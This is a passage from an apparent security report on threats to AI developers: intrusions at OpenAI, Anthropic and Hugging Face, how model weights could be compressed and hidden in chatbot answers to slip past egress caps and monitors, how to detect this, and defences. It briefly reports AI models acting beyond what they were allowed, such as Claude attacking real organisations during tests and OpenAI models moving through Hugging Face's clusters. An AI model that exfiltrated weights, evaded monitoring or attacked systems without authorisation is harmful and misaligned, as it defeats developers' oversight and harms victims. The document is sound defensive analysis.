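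*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data that other hackers stole from Mercor. If this is right, the Mercor breach helped the group find a restricted model at one of Mercor's customers.

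Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The statement does not mention weights. The published accounts describe people sending prompts to a model on someone else's servers, although the word "leaked" in Fortune's headline suggests that a file got out. These people could use the model only as long as nobody blocked their access.

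David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, and even if it is correct, it means only that China had used the model.

### Researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Two security startups got into leading developers' internal systems in 2026 and then reported what they found. In July, researchers from Hacktron AI started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* explains that a flaw in the forum and a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on let them take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One account was connected to OpenAI's private code, and the researchers proposed a harmless change to that code to prove they had access. They say they stopped there and did not study or download the code.

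In October, Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems. After its staff had tried and failed for a few days, its AI agents got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not accessed source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

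Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and benefits from an alarming report. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral would have gained a great deal from showing that its agents had come near a model's weights, so the absence of any such finding in the published accounts is stronger evidence that they did not.

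Nobody reports that either team tried to reach the model weights, so the evidence doesn't support Infobae's conclusion that AI developers' strong protection of their models kept the intruders out. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for The Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better. The two break-ins show how far a small team can get into an AI company's ordinary systems, but not how hard it would be to reach the model from there.

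There is also no confirmed theft of weights in the earlier breaches at OpenAI and Mercor, or at Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports no sign of tampering with public models at Hugging Face.

### When an intruder does reach the weights

An intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models, reached a model's weights and replaced them. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) relays the company's disclosure. From 8 to 10 November, customers who sent requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got answers from an altered copy that refused almost nothing. The altered model scored the same as the original on two tests of ability, so customers would have had trouble noticing the change.

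Anyone can download the original weights, so there was nothing to steal. But an intruder who can replace the file that a server loads can often read it too. The same break-in at a company serving a secret model might have let the intruder steal its weights.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The three companies had not replied to Fox News by publication. In September Anthropic described a larger campaign of 151 million queries that it linked to Alibaba (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using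 Claude*).

Anthropic competes with these companies, and it could not measure how much they had gained. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that a distilled model is also usually much weaker than the original. The paper cites one partial exception to the rule that queries don't reveal weights. In 2024, researchers recovered the exact final layer of a model through its API, but not the rest of the model.

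### How much does silence prove?

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the log may show nothing unusual, as in the invented laptop example.

Victims also miss much less careful intrusions. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 transcripts of its own tests, it found three cases in which Claude had attacked real organisations instead of simulated ones. Two of the three organisations reportedly did not know until Anthropic told them (UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*). Three cases is a tiny sample, and a leading AI developer probably monitors its systems more closely than these organisations did.

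A developer that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet, and so may the government officials it tells. A spy also has good reason to say nothing, though an extortionist has to prove they have the weights to get paid.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we initially put the chance that a given kind of attacker has stolen a leading developer's weights at 20%. If thefts by extortionists become public nine times in ten, the lack of public cases so far should lower that estimate to about 2%. If thefts by spies become public only one time in four, it should lower the estimate only to about 16%.

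### Which attackers could do it?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes by ability and defines five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels.

| Level | Whom it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
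| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or attacking whoever is easiest |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

Level 5 is the least certain. RAND's wording, in that summary, is that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop these operations.

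Most of the attackers described so far, such as buyers of stealer logs and operators of mining botnets, belong in the first three classes. Intelligence services belong in the last two, and their thefts are the least likely to become public.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

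Neither company has published a RAND level for itself in response. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little to gain by understating its own security.

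The Cathedral and Hacktron break-ins are consistent with a rating near level 3, because the levels describe how well a developer protects its weights. A company can guard its weights closely while running its payroll on ordinary software.

### How long does it take to copy a trillion parameters?

Weights are unusual loot because the file is so large. The time to copy them depends on three quantities:

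**Time = number of parameters × size of each parameter ÷ transfer rate**

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a network or data centre, slows the theft down. If the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, the same terabyte takes 100 days to copy out, even if the thief uses the entire allowance. The intruder at Hugging Face was inside for about two and a half days and could have taken at most 25 gigabytes under this cap, or 2.5% of the file. To take all of it, the thief would have to stay hidden for 100 days while the company replaces credentials, updates software and checks its traffic.

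A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody knows how the thief got in or how they disguise the data, but it has to cover everything that leaves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A cap applied to each server separately could miss that.

### Making the weights smaller

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the file first. Ten-fold compression would cut the 100 days to 10. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later.

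The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate model and trains it further to recover its abilities.

The test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters. The repair used a billion tokens of training data, about one seven-thousandth of the amount used to train the original model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

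| Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |

The paper rounds the third row up to 16-fold. That model's exam score fell only slightly, but it got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, although the paper describes its performance as undiminished. The results were weaker on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, though the researchers used only a twentieth as much data for the repair.

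The abstract also mentions 100-fold compression, a figure extrapolated from Llama-3-70B, whose weights the method could reproduce closely at 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. Nobody has published such a test on a model as large as the ones that leading developers keep secret.

These ratios also start from 16 bits per parameter, while the trillion-parameter model in the example uses 8. The more a developer has already compressed its model, the less a thief gains by compressing it further.

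| Bits per parameter | File size | At 10 gigabits per second | Under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 100 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 14 days |
| 0.8 (ten-fold) | 100 GB | 80 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.1 (untested) | 12.5 GB | 10 seconds | 30 hours |

The ten-fold figure is plausible, but it falls between the second-smallest and smallest versions of the small Qwen model, where losses begin to appear.

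### Hiding the weights in a chatbot's answers

If a company inspects everything that leaves its servers, a thief cannot simply send out a large file. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customers. Hiding data inside something innocent is called steganography. For example, a sentence can carry a few hidden bits in the choice between words that would both fit.

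They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits, 200,000 fake accounts (0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users), and hidden data in a tenth of each answer. They also assume 32-fold compression, which is more than in any of their tests on the small model. Their formula then gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
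| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Whether a service sends pictures and sound matters even more than compression here, because they contain far more data in which to hide something.

The attack's estimated chance of success depends on the paper's guess that the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing it each day. At that rate, the 188-day attack would succeed 83% of the time. At 1% a day, the attack would succeed only 15% of the time. The paper also treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, although running 200,000 fake accounts and compressing a huge file on a busy server would surely make an attacker easier to notice.

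Brown and colleagues tested a way to recognise stolen weights by hiding a 128-bit mark in them that records where and when that copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, and the owner would need to obtain the stolen copy to find the mark.

### Checking the answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues looked for a way to detect the hidden data itself. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens again. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware leave about 2% of tokens uncertain. A thief hiding data in the output has to change some tokens, and most of those changes would not match a second run.

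The system records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate server reruns a random sample and flags tokens that the genuine model would have been very unlikely to choose. Checking takes less computing time than producing the answers, because the server can check all the tokens in an answer at once.

The researchers tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to avoid being flagged could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. If stealing a terabyte would take one day using all of the traffic, it would take more than 200 days under this limit. By then, the developer may have replaced the model with a better one.

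The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while only one answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. A security team could investigate alarms much more easily at the lower rate.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. The thief must be unable to tamper with the checking server or the records, predict which answers the server will check, or get the weights out another way, such as through a developer's laptop. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that leave more tokens undecided. Most of the intruders in the incident reports would not have encountered this defence, because they took files directly from storage with a valid credential.

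### Making the answers smaller

A strict cap also restricts legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who reads 10 pages a day receives about 30 kilobytes, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day is enough for about 333,000 people. A popular service has many times that number of users.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes compressing answers before they leave the protected area and expanding them outside it, so that serving the same customers uses less of the daily allowance. If answers shrank to a tenth of their size, the company could lower the allowance to one gigabyte a day, and stealing the uncompressed terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days. Text compresses well because a language model can predict most of it, so only the parts it fails to predict need to be sent.

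In tests, a small model adapted to the topic losslessly compressed chat text to about 9% of its size, by a measure that counts tokens rather than bytes. Asking the large model for a brief rewrite reduced maths answers to between 3% and 4% of their size, but the customer then reads a different text.

The most extreme version sends only ten bits. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Among problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, this corrected 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

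Haiku achieved much of that improvement without the ten bits. On a test of school maths, it corrected 19% of the failed problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On competition maths, it corrected 11% alone and 7% with Opus. In the main tests, Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which it could not do for a real customer. The method is untested on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing.

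Lossless compression is therefore the more convincing basis for a tighter cap, but it requires the computers at both ends to calculate exactly the same probabilities. The rounding differences that complicate checking answers can also make a compressed answer unreadable.

A cap on the serving cluster also does not protect a checkpoint stored in an ordinary cloud bucket.

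## What do threat reports show about how the attacks have changed?

Security companies' counts of how intruders got into their customers' systems often disagree, in one case within a single report. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, despite its title. In the incidents Google saw on its own cloud, attackers got in through flaws in customers' software 44.5% of the time and through weak or missing credentials 27.2% of the time. It was the first time software flaws had led since the series began in 2021. A few pages later, the report attributes 83% of cloud break-ins to identity problems and only 2% to software flaws.

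### Two groups of victims

Google describes both the 83% and the 44.5% as the way attackers first got in. Intruders who enter through a flaw usually go on to steal credentials, but by that description neither figure includes the later theft. The figures differ because Google counted different victims and used "identity" very broadly.

| Way in, second half of 2025 | Incidents on Google Cloud | Mandiant's investigations |
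|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 2% |
| Weak, missing or stolen credentials | 27.2% | 21% |
| Misconfiguration | 21.0% | 7% |
| Phishing, including by telephone | Not listed | 31% |
| Suppliers and poisoned software | Not listed | 24% |
| Insiders | Not listed | 7% |
| Other | 7.4% | 8% |

Mandiant is Google's incident response company. Its 83% includes phishing, suppliers and insiders, and credentials alone account for a similar share of both groups.

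The most likely reason for the gap between 44.5% and 2% is that the victims were running different kinds of software. On Google Cloud, attackers mostly exploited programs that customers had installed on rented servers and Kubernetes clusters. Mandiant's cases also include online software such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365. Companies that use Salesforce don't run the Salesforce servers themselves, so they can't leave them unpatched, and an intruder has to log in through someone's account or get in through a connected supplier. Mandiant's clients have also usually lost something valuable enough to justify paying an investigator, and data theft was the aim in 73% of its cases. A company that finds a cryptocurrency miner on a forgotten server will probably just delete the server instead of hiring an investigator.

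Most AI companies resemble both the victims on Google Cloud, because they run their own AI gateways or model servers, and Mandiant's clients, because their staff use ChatGPT and Slack.

### How large was the shift?

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) found that weak or missing credentials led in the first half of 2025, with 47.1%. Remote code execution rose from 2.9% in that period to 13.6% in the later edition. The later edition also compares the 2.9% with its 44.5% for software flaws, a fifteen-fold rise, but the 44.5% includes other vulnerable software as well as remote code execution.

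The true rise was still large. Google's listed categories for early 2025 leave only 5.9% of incidents unexplained, so software flaws of all kinds made up at most about 9%, unless Google counted some under another category. A share that low would make the increase about five-fold or more.

Google does not say how many incidents it counted. The smallest totals that would produce its percentages are 34 for the first half of the year and 81 for the second, although larger multiples would also fit. If those are the real totals, remote code execution rose from one incident to 11. Google cautions that the data are a subset and may not represent all its customers.

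With so few cases, one month of heavy attacks could determine the result. The React2Shell flaw became public in December 2025, and within about 48 hours Google saw criminals using it to install cryptocurrency miners. Google suggests that attackers turned to software flaws because its stricter default settings had made weak credentials harder to find. That may be partly right, but it is an explanation that makes Google look good, and a flaw as serious as React2Shell would have raised the share of attacks that used software flaws anyway.

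Google's Anton Chuvakin writes in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (Security Boulevard, 2026) that the debate over credentials and vulnerabilities is "rather pointless", because the answer is both and depends on the environment.

### What other companies counted

IBM (2026) found a similar rise in attacks that exploit software flaws. Exploited vulnerabilities were the leading cause of the incidents its X-Force team observed in 2025, accounting for 40%, and attacks that began with a public-facing application rose by 44%.

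IBM's press release attributes the 44% to missing authentication and attackers' use of AI to find weaknesses, while IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) attributes it to supply-chain attacks on software developers. Both could have contributed, but a count of break-ins cannot show which did, so the AI explanation is best treated as IBM's opinion.

The reports on early 2026 mostly show the opposite. Cynet (2026), a security company, says that 80% of the break-ins to its clients' computers in the first half of the year began with a stolen identity. It also attributes 27% to VPN appliances, which staff use to connect from outside. These add up to 107%, so Cynet must have counted some cases in both groups, probably those where an intruder used a stolen password on a VPN.

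Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers only ransomware, reports that 67% of the cases the company investigated between April and June began with stolen credentials for VPNs and remote desktops, down from 74% in the previous quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026) reports that Darktrace, another security company, saw attackers continue to shift from exploiting software to taking over accounts.

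| Reporter | Cases | Period | Leading way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Incidents on its own cloud | Second half of 2025 | Software flaws, 44.5% |
| Google Cloud | Mandiant's investigations | Second half of 2025 | Identity problems, 83% |
| IBM | Incidents its team observed | 2025 | Software flaws, 40% |
| Cynet | Break-ins to clients' computers | First half of 2026 | Stolen identities, 80% |
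| Beazley Security | Ransomware cases | April to June 2026 | Stolen credentials, 67% |

None of the 2026 figures covers the same kind of victim as Google Cloud's 44.5%, so they do not show that software flaws lost their lead in that group. They do show that software flaws did not lead for every kind of victim. The top row alone could give the false impression that attackers have stopped using passwords.

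### Why totals and growth rates mislead

*Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's annual report, in which intrusions as a whole rose by about 4% and cybercrime aimed at cloud systems rose by 171% over roughly the same year. If both figures count the same kind of event and other intrusions stayed level, cloud-focused crime made up only about 2% of intrusions the year before. If its share was larger, other intrusions must have fallen. Either way, the 171% rise is weak evidence of how common these attacks are.

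Counts of software flaws depend just as much on the measure used. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's figures, and the security company Forescout has published its own.

| Reporter | Comparison | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Disclosed: January to August 2026. Exploited: monthly average, 2025 to 2026 | Up 113% | Up 67% |
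| Forescout | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Up 51% | Up 11% |
| Beazley Security | First to second quarter of 2026 | Up 36% | Up 10% |

Google's percentages are calculated from its published counts. Google keeps its own count of exploitation, while Forescout and Beazley Security use additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws, which also depend on when CISA learns of an attack and decides to list it. All three agree that disclosures are growing faster than exploitation, and that conclusion is more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

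More disclosures may also mean defenders are doing better. Researchers now use AI agents to look for flaws, and software makers can fix the flaws they report. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 flaws disclosed in 2026.

Some totals are probably wrong. Beazley Security says the TanStack attack led to more than 500 million downloads of infected packages within hours. Over five hours, that would be nearly 1.7 million downloads a minute, about a thousand times the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM. The figure may be a count of every download of the affected packages, including clean versions and downloads from other weeks.

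Totals of stolen passwords have a similar problem. Sellers can repackage old stealer logs, so the number of credentials on offer in a year is not the number stolen that year. Reports may also count one infected machine as one victim or as several hundred passwords. These problems may also affect IBM's count of ChatGPT credentials for sale.

Arrests and seizures are also a poor guide to how much theft is going on. Beazley Security reports that police disrupted the StealC infostealer in Operation Endgame, and that the malware's developers released a new version within four days. They offered the old version's source code for $60,000.

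### How much faster are attackers?

Google Cloud says the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. The React2Shell miners are a good example. Google's other example, a flaw in the XWiki collaboration software, is weaker because CISA had already listed that flaw as exploited on 30 October, and the mining Google describes took place in November.

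CrowdStrike's data also suggest that attackers act quickly once demonstration code for a flaw is public. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation the company saw of such flaws took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure covers only exploited flaws, so it isn't the share of all flaws that attackers exploit within two days. The 48 hours start when someone publishes working code, which may be some time after the flaw itself becomes public.

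Attackers also still use old flaws. Forescout reports that 46% of the flaws CISA added to its list in the first half of 2026 had been public since before the year began. The React2Keys attacker relied on a flaw that was eleven months old. Companies that install every fix within a week are more exposed than they used to be, but they are still harder targets than companies that never install fixes.

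Other parts of an attack have sped up too. CrowdStrike describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Some intruders specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a ransomware gang. daily.dev's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report, says this hand-off took 22 seconds in 2025, down from eight hours. That is too little time to advertise the access and find a buyer, so the two sides had presumably arranged the hand-off beforehand. If so, it got faster because criminals changed how they do business, which didn't require AI.

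According to the same summary, the median time intruders spent inside a network before discovery rose to 14 days, so faster break-ins do not necessarily lead to shorter intrusions.

### From writing code to running attacks

Google's reports on AI misuse describe a rapid change during 2026. Google Cloud reports that in the second half of 2025, attackers who had poisoned a software package used a language model to search for credentials. They then abused the trust between a build service and a cloud account, and went from a developer's computer to full control of the cloud in under 72 hours.

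In May 2026, Google described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believes attackers developed with AI. ITmedia's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け* (2026) explains that the flaw let criminals bypass two-factor login in an open-source administration tool. The tool's login rules contradicted each other. A conventional scanner would not flag such code, but a language model may detect that it does not do what the developer intended. The criminals planned to use the exploit in a large campaign with other groups.

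A September report described a criminal who broke into a company's cloud account and launched a mass search for credentials in under six hours. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, an AI agent managed the scanning, fixed faults as they came up and kept changing its network address to avoid detection.

In November, Google reported attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved in those steps. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from an exposed server running a program called exploit_agent. When a popular web application received a fix, the program compared the code before and after, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. A language model then wrote an exploit, and the program ran it. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but automation lets one person watch many applications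 at once.

The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. But it also contained ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors, and it is unclear from the published accounts which break-ins the AI achieved. A person had set up the system and supplied it with API keys, and a note in the configuration file described the project as a pilot.

Other attackers use ready-made tools such as ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to find weaknesses in networks. Its makers intended it for authorised testing, but on 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The victims include South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google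 Warns*.

An attack run by AI mostly follows the same steps as one run by people. In 2025, suspected North Korean hackers stole several million dollars from a cryptocurrency company. Google Cloud reports that they tricked a developer into opening a malicious file and used the developer's access to enter the company's cloud. They then stole a powerful service account token, got into a privileged Kubernetes pod and found a database password in an environment variable. Google does not mention any use of AI by the group. A year later, OpenAI's models used many of the same kinds of credential at Hugging Face.

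Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but with much greater speed and scale. Beazley Security similarly reported in August that cases like JadePuffer, which Sysdig assessed as the first ransomware campaign that a language model ran from start to finish, had not changed how most intrusions began.

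AI has also produced a good deal of useless work. After two flaws in the PHP programming language were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of AI-written exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check them all.

Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or between February and May 2027. This forecast is cautious if it covers every kind of attacker, since OpenAI's models had already moved through Hugging Face's clusters in July without anyone directing them. It makes more sense as a forecast of how soon criminals and spies will use the existing models and tools well.

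### Which attacks get noticed?

Investigators learned about exploit_agent, Bissa and UAT-10608 because the attackers had left a server or control panel open. Careful attackers do not appear in such reports, so the published cases may make attackers as a whole look clumsier than they are.

Google can see how people misuse its own Gemini models, but not the prompts attackers send to models they run privately. Ynet describes a Chinese espionage group that installs open models on its victims' cloud computers. This gives the group free computing power and keeps its prompts away from any provider that might block them. As more attackers do the same, providers could see less misuse while total misuse grows.

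Attackers who use tools such as ARTEX currently accept more noise in exchange for speed, according to Google, and the tools leave recognisable traces. Defenders may therefore catch a larger share of AI-run attacks than of quiet manual ones, which would make threat reports overstate the proportion of attacks that are AI-run. Once the tools become stealthier, a fall in detections would not prove that attackers had stopped using them.

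Public records do not show how much AI contributes to finding security flaws. The standard catalogue has no label for flaws found with AI, as Google points out, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without listing them. Forescout says its data do not show how much of the increase in disclosures is due to AI.

Commercial interests favour the same emphasis as the headlines. Google, IBM and CrowdStrike all sell AI-based defences, and all three conclude that customers need them. The cases they describe may be entirely accurate, but these companies have little reason to lead with the finding that most intruders still use a stolen password.

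### What has changed for AI systems in particular?

Faster exploitation, telephone scams and attacks through suppliers affect AI companies in the same way as every other company that uses the cloud. CrowdStrike saw the number of intrusions that began with a telephone scam rise by 134% between 2024 and 2025, then double in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months.

The number of known flaws has grown faster in AI software. Google counted 2,076 between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in the last eight months, or about four times as many per month as in 2025. Tools for building AI agents and workflows, such as Langflow and Flowise, accounted for 782 of the 2026 flaws, and programs that serve models, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, accounted for 212. Nearly a quarter of the flaws in serving software either left an interface without a login or let an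 attacker make the server fetch an address of their choice. Google warns that attackers could use these flaws to steal model checkpoints, among other things.

Google could confirm exploitation of only a handful of these flaws, including the LiteLLM flaw and two in Langflow. If a handful means about five, the exploitation rate is 0.24%, almost the same as for software in general. As of September, Google had not seen anyone exploit a flaw in AI infrastructure before it became public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

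But these counts miss much of the danger. Attackers can use an open Ollama server or poison a package such as LiteLLM without exploiting a listed flaw in the victim's software. A company could fix every listed vulnerability in its AI software and still be exposed to several of the most harmful attacks so far.

Attackers' aims have changed more clearly than their ways of getting in. Mandiant classified hijacking cloud resources as the attackers' aim in 5% of cases in late 2025. Google's examples of such hijacking are phishing pages and fraudulent text messages, and none involves an AI model. In 2026 Mandiant handled several cases of LLMjacking. That is a small number, but a thief with the same cloud credential in 2025 might have used it only to mine cryptocurrency.

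Attackers have also begun to use AI tools to hide their activity. Hindustan Times reports that a North Korean group changed Claude Code's settings on victims' computers so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. The suspected attackers named the GitHub tokens they created after Microsoft Copilot, so that anyone reviewing a list of tokens would mistake them for part of a familiar product.

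TeamPCP put comments about making biological or nuclear weapons into its malicious code to exploit the safety rules of AI models, according to Ynet. An AI security scanner may refuse to process a file with such comments, which lets the malware through without inspection. Hugging Face's investigators accidentally triggered similar refusals when they gave attack logs to hosted models.

Google also says attackers increasingly target AI models and source code (AzerNEWS, *Google*, 2026). The Chinese group that runs open models on victims' computers steals AI research from universities, medical institutions and defence organisations in North America.

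## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

Most of these attacks needed several mistakes in a row, so correcting one of them could have stopped the attack or limited the damage. The table lists one of these mistakes for each main case. The third column is mostly inferred from the published accounts, because nobody has rerun the incidents with the control in place. The best evidence comes from the few controls that worked during the attacks.

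| Case | Step that failed | Control that would have broken the chain | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealers on developers' laptops | A copied session token worked on another computer | Device-bound sessions | Use the account from the infected laptop, or steal API keys |
| ShadowRay | Ray accepted jobs from anyone on the internet | A private network | Submit jobs from another hijacked machine on that network |
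| PoeLLM | LiteLLM gateways lacked a fix that was months old | The fix, or a private network | Enter through other software |
| React2Keys | Websites lacked an eleven-month-old fix | The fix | Use keys stolen before the owner installed it |
| Trivy to LiteLLM | A scanner could read a permanent publishing key | Separate build steps and a short-lived key | Poison other projects that ran Trivy |
| Users of the poisoned LiteLLM | Computers installed a version less than three hours old | A pinned version or a one-day wait | Steal from anyone who updated at once |
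| TanStack | A stranger's code could alter files that the release process used | Separate caches | Try to get a malicious change approved |
| OpenAI's two devices | They downloaded a newly published package | A waiting period | Steal an employee's login in another way |
| Hugging Face | A pod could fetch its server's credentials, and the storage driver could create pods anywhere | Blocking the metadata service and narrowing the driver's rights | Read the worker's own secrets, including a database password |
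| Jet Night's supplier | Stolen keys had very high limits | A hard spending cap | Spend up to the cap and read any data the keys opened |

### Short-lived identities in place of stored keys

With workload identity, the cloud provider identifies a program by where it runs, so the program doesn't need a stored key. In Kubernetes, the cluster signs a token that names the pod's service account. The program presents the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and returns credentials that soon expire. This leaves no permanent cloud key for an infostealer or a React2Shell script to copy.

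Short-lived credentials work best against thieves who wait before using what they stole. With such credentials, the AWS keys that probably leaked in 2022 would have been useless by late 2025, and LiteLLM's publishing credential would have been useless five days after the Trivy attack. TeamPCP also poisoned the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company, which then switched to short-lived publishing credentials, according to Akamai.

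Workload identity protects much less against malware already inside the program. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed an attack on a model-serving pod in which credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived. If the credentials were valid for an hour, the thief had more than 58 minutes to use them, and malware that stays in the pod can keep requesting new ones. Sharma and Sedai, who work at Microsoft, also report that 51% of the workload identities they observed were inactive. Companies can delete most of those with little trouble.

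A gateway may still have to hold ordinary API keys for providers that accept nothing else. These keys can be kept in a separate vault that adds them to outgoing requests, so the program never holds them. The vault that Kenney and colleagues tested passed all 16 of their checks. The key did not appear in the program's environment, in the files they searched or in requests to unrelated services. The test was small and run by the vendor, and it showed only that the key stayed hidden. An intruder who controls the program can still send requests through the vault. On the researchers' own risk scale, the vault cut the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a key with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15.

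For people's logins, device-bound sessions would stop someone who buys a stealer log from using its session tokens on another device, but they wouldn't stop an intruder who is still on the victim's computer. They also don't cover API keys.

### What IMDSv2 blocks

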